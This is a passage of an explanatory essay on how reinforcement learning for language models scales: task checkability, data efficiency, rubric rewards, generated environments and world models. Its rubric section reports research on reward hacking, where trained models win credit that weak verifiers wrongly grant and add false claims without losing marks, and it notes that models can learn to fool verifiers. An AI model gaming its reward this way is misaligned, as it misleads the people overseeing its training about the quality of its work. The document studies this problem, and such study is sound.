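Patel argues that a task must be both checkable and "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand coding agents identical copies of a repository with a missing feature, but can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them.

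Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why models improved more slowly at computer use than at programming, even though a program can easily check whether an order went through. Replicas of websites solve the problem but take a lot of work to build, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that many are too buggy to be useful. Patel expects rapid progress once models can build accurate replicas themselves. The recent rise in computer-use scores fits that prediction, though developers haven't disclosed what caused it.

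Replicas won't help train models to build a business, win a court case or get a candidate elected. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun that time with one decision changed to see whether it mattered. GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from a single attempt. Other RL algorithms can learn from one attempt per problem, but they still need a great many attempts overall.

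*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, replies that more work is verifiable than it seems if one counts the parts of a task separately. For example, a model can practise finding relevant legal precedents thousands of times, even though each court trial happens only once. This again raises the question of transfer, since a model that is good at every part might not make good decisions about the whole case.

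### How many examples a model needs

Replays matter because models need a lot of practice. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this nearly a millionfold difference, though at the low end of his range, 10 trillion tokens, it is only 50,000-fold.

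Patel rejects the objection that evolution gave people the equivalent of pre-training, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store a trained network. Patel adds that models still need huge amounts of data after pre-training. To teach a model one professional skill, developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and scoring criteria. The model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student does a textbook exercise once or twice.

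Larger models learn more from each example, but Patel argues that size can't close the gap. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, limited model size and limited data each add a separate amount to the loss. If both exponents are near 0.35, the two amounts are about equal in a model that makes the best use of its compute. An infinitely large model would remove the first amount, so the second could double without raising the total. That would reduce the data needed by a factor of 2^(1/0.35), or about 7. Patel's figure is about 10, and both are far smaller than the 50,000-fold gap.

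This calculation concerns predicting text from scratch, so it is little help in estimating how many examples a trained model needs to learn a new skill. Amodei points out that models adapt well to new material within a prompt of a million tokens, which would take a person days or weeks to read. He thinks this ability, together with what models learn in pre-training and RL, may be enough for most work.

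Patel also accepts that inefficient training can be worthwhile, because a developer trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. Many office tasks are common enough for developers to collect plenty of examples. His argument is therefore strongest for work that is rare or impossible to repeat, where more spending cannot produce the data. For other work, his argument depends on how far RL gains transfer when developers broaden the training.

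### Questions from many disciplines

One way to broaden RL is to keep the right-or-wrong reward but ask about more subjects. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about 230,000 questions with short answers from websites, covering physics, chemistry, finance, the humanities and other fields. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash attempt each question eight times, then dropped the questions it always missed, many of which were probably faulty, and the ones it always got right.

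A rule-based checker would mark "4.9 N·m" wrong if the reference answer is "4.9 J", although the two are equal. The researchers therefore trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to compare answers. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini judged correct, the model accepted 79% and a rule-based checker accepted 22%.

They then used GRPO to train pre-trained Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Training the 4-billion-parameter model took about two days on 32 GPUs, or roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, 1.5% of what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's RL. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from 14 subject areas, rose from 51.6% to 62.8%.

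Most of these exam subjects also appear in the training questions, so that result is largely in-domain. A second set of runs, which used only the mathematics questions, is a better test of transfer. The table gives the scores in per cent. SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate-level disciplines.

| Model | Training questions | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 47.7 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
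| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics only | 56.9 | 29.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All fields | 58.9 | 34.2 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 53.3 | 30.7 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics only | 64.8 | 35.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | All fields | 66.6 | 39.5 | 53.9 |

Training on mathematics alone produced more than four-fifths of the gain on MMLU-Pro for both models. On SuperGPQA, it produced about 40% of the smaller model's gain and 55% of the larger one's. Wider training therefore helped most on the test with the most specialised subjects. For exam questions at least, these figures are also evidence against a founder's remark to Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well than others.

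The gains may again come partly from learning to finish an answer. Qwen's ordinary instruction-trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% on MMLU-Pro, only a point below the RL-trained one. After 120 steps, training with the rule-based checker gave 58.1%, only two points below the 60.1% from the better verifier, even though the checker rejected most of the correct answers. A small difference would be expected if much of the gain needed little guidance from the reward. The 4-billion-parameter model improved least in law among the 14 areas on MMLU-Pro, by 3.2 points, and its law score on SuperGPQA rose by only 0.1.

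A verifier model, which checks answers during training, uses memory and compute, and the model being trained can learn to fool it. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) drops the verifier and trains the model to make the reference answer as probable as possible after its own reasoning. This method matched or exceeded training with a verifier on MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and other tests, with less compute. It still needs a reference answer, which tasks such as writing an essay or giving advice don't have.

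### Scoring by written criteria

For such tasks, developers can use a rubric, a list of criteria written for one request. A language model acting as verifier decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the likely illness, 3 for naming the test that would confirm it, and 2 for explaining when to seek urgent help. A response that meets the first and last criteria earns 7 of 10 points, for a reward of 0.7.

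In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable this reward is. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the same responses by the same rubrics. The researchers counted how often all three judges disagreed with the training verifier on criteria it had newly marked as met since the last check.

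| Field | Verifier | Share of new credits that all three judges rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 39% at first, 65% by the end |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21% throughout |
| Science | Weak | 63% at first, 75% by the end |
| Science | Strong | 19–28% throughout |

Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the judges on 83% of medical criteria, so its overall accuracy gave little indication of how badly it would do once training began. Once a model has met the criteria it can meet, it can raise its reward further only by writing things that the verifier wrongly accepts. The share of new credits that are mistaken can therefore rise even if the verifier gets no worse. The verifier's most common mistake was to give full credit when a response met only one part of a two-part criterion.

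The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate rubric-based set of medical conversations. With the weak verifier, the model's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score was still rising when training ended, at 0.316. Training rewards did not show the decline, but Mahmoud and colleagues could detect it from the model's own probabilities. They had the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This measure rose and fell with the judges' scores, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training without paying for three frontier judges.

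A strong verifier costs much more to run. The gains from training with one held up when a different verifier scored the responses, but judges who compared overall quality without seeing a rubric preferred the model from before RL. The trained model's responses had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the criteria in these rubrics had positive weights, so a response could meet every one, add a false claim and still earn full marks.

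Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, try to limit verifier errors in tasks that combine images and text. For criteria with a definite answer, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. A judge model scores only the criteria that no program can check. This makes scoring stricter, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubric.

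The evidence of transfer from rubrics is more encouraging. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment that used expert-written rubrics to train models with 4 to 235 billion parameters to follow complex instructions. The models also improved on agent benchmarks that weren't part of the training. The survey also cites a finding that combining rubrics for open questions with verifiers for closed ones works better than using either alone. That agrees with Yin and colleagues, whose reward model for chat requests also improved performance in mathematics.

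### Environments built by models

Human-built environments are expensive, so developers increasingly have models write them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek does this for programming. One agent prepares the files, tests and instructions in an isolated container and removes any trace of the solution. Several other agents attempt the task. A separate agent then checks the environment and the attempts for factual errors, tests that don't match the instructions, and ways to earn the reward without completing the task.

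He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured whether developers should spend their budget on more environments, more tasks or more attempts. They trained Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on programming, web browsing and the use of apps, and checked the pattern on a Llama model. They define the loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate and fit

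loss = floor + constant / D^α

where D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts. They also distinguish new worlds, such as an unfamiliar repository or app, from new structure, such as different tools or data formats within the same world. The last column of the table follows from the exponents.

| What the developer adds | Exponent α | Fall in loss above the floor when the number doubles |
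|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structures | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |

(The figures for tasks and attempts come from the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, and the other two from several fields.)

Adding environments helped most, adding tasks came second, and repeating attempts helped least in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and field. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no gain. Two runs with the same compute but different mixtures of environments, tasks and attempts ended 14 percentage points apart. Returns from adding environments still diminish, since each doubling of their number removes only about a quarter of the remaining gap above the floor.

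He and colleagues also found that artificial environments can outnumber real ones by about nine to one before performance starts to collapse, compared with about three to one for tasks. They tested the models' programming and app use on repositories or apps absent from training. These tests measure transfer to new surroundings within a field, so they don't show that an agent trained on programming would improve at office work.

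Other experiments also show that variety matters. *Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000 environments, each a small program with a database and tools. Training in 10 of them severely damaged the agent's performance on outside tests of tool use, while training in 100 improved it substantially and training in 526 improved it further. Xi and colleagues trained their agents in one environment at a time, and the weak transfer they found may be partly due to habits that suit only that environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that scores rise with the logarithm of the number of environments but soon level off if the environments are too alike.

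*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports that an agent for using apps improved steadily as the number of generated training apps grew from 240 to 969. The developers suggest that extending the trend could predict further gains. But the evaluation also used generated apps, so the trend shows progress on the kinds of apps the generator produces and may not hold for real ones.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports results from a far larger model. DeepSeek trained the model with RL using only generated agent tasks, on which an earlier version had scored 12%. The model improved substantially on three outside benchmarks, Tau2Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. These also test agents' tool use, so they are new tasks within the same broad field.

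Few experiments test a field that is entirely absent from training. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares two training runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One used 20,000 generated programming problems in four environments, with tasks such as working out a program's output or finding an input that breaks it. The other used 25,000 real contest problems. The model trained on the varied generated problems did better on the mathematics benchmarks MATH500 and AIME 2024. The objections about Qwen and answer format apply less to a Llama model that could already follow instructions, so this is some of the better evidence that variety improves transfer, although mathematics is closely related to programming.

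Benchmarks may also exaggerate transfer. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggests that developers inadvertently design training environments to resemble the tests they want models to do well on. If models then generalise poorly, their scores will rise faster than their usefulness. A benchmark can count as unseen because none of its tasks appeared in training, even if its tools and style of problem closely match those of the training environments.

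### Learning from written feedback

When a program crashes, the error message often identifies the faulty line, but a right-or-wrong reward records only a zero. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also uses the message. It works like the self-distillation in the previous section, except that the teacher's prompt contains feedback on the model's own attempt instead of an expert's answer. If the feedback lowers the teacher's probability for a wrong variable name from 0.5 to 0.05, the update discourages that name and leaves most of the program alone.

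The method can learn from a problem even when every attempt fails, whereas GRPO gets no signal in that case. On hard problems with a right-or-wrong reward, it needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find solutions equally reliably. It needs no separate teacher or reward model, but the model has to process each attempt a second time.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model write a corrected answer after reading the feedback, then trains it to give such answers on the first attempt. Both methods depend on the model understanding the criticism, and wrong criticism would teach it mistakes. Needing a third as many attempts means the model learns the problem at hand faster, which is useful when each attempt uses a lot of resources, but it isn't evidence that the learning transfers to another field.

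### Reinforcement learning during pre-training

Ordinary text covers far more subjects than any set of environments, so some researchers apply RL to text. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, have a model reason before it predicts the next token and reward it if the prediction is right. The text already contains the answer, so nobody has to write tasks or rubrics. Prediction accuracy improved steadily with more training compute, and the model was a better starting point for later RL. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict a whole segment of text instead of one token.

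*RLP* (2025) rewards reasoning that makes the actual next token more probable. The reward is the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rises, so an increase from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a reward of ln 2.5, or about 0.92. The model therefore learns from every position it trains on, even when it can't predict the token outright.

Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way raised its average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 19%. Qwen models improve most easily in those fields, so the result doesn't yet show that RL on general text brings general gains. The method also takes much more computation than ordinary pre-training. A model might generate 200 tokens of reasoning before predicting each token of text, whereas in ordinary pre-training it generates none.

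### World models and learning from experience

Some researchers expect more from a different design than from any extension of this recipe. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes two main alternatives, which can be combined.

A world model learns to predict what will happen next, including the results of a particular action. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, favours an architecture called JEPA, which predicts a compressed description of the scene without irrelevant detail, whereas a language model predicts exact words. An agent with a world model could try out actions in simulation and carry out only the best one. It would then need less real practice, which addresses Patel's objection about tasks that nobody can replay.

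A robot using Meta's world model V-JEPA 2 moved specific objects on command, although it had never seen them before. This is real transfer, but within a single physical skill. Planning with world models has so far worked only for fairly short, specific tasks, and LeCun's company AMI Labs wants to extend the approach to longer chains of cause and effect. Supporters hope it could eventually plan abstract work such as entering a new market, but nobody has demonstrated this.

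The other approach is to learn by trial and error, without any text written by people. Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab is pursuing this, and the Atari agents that Ord cites as a precedent for narrow gains learned this way. Real-world experience is also slow to collect. Waymo's driving system, which learns on roads and in simulation, has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 to 50 hours of practice, and can also do many other things.
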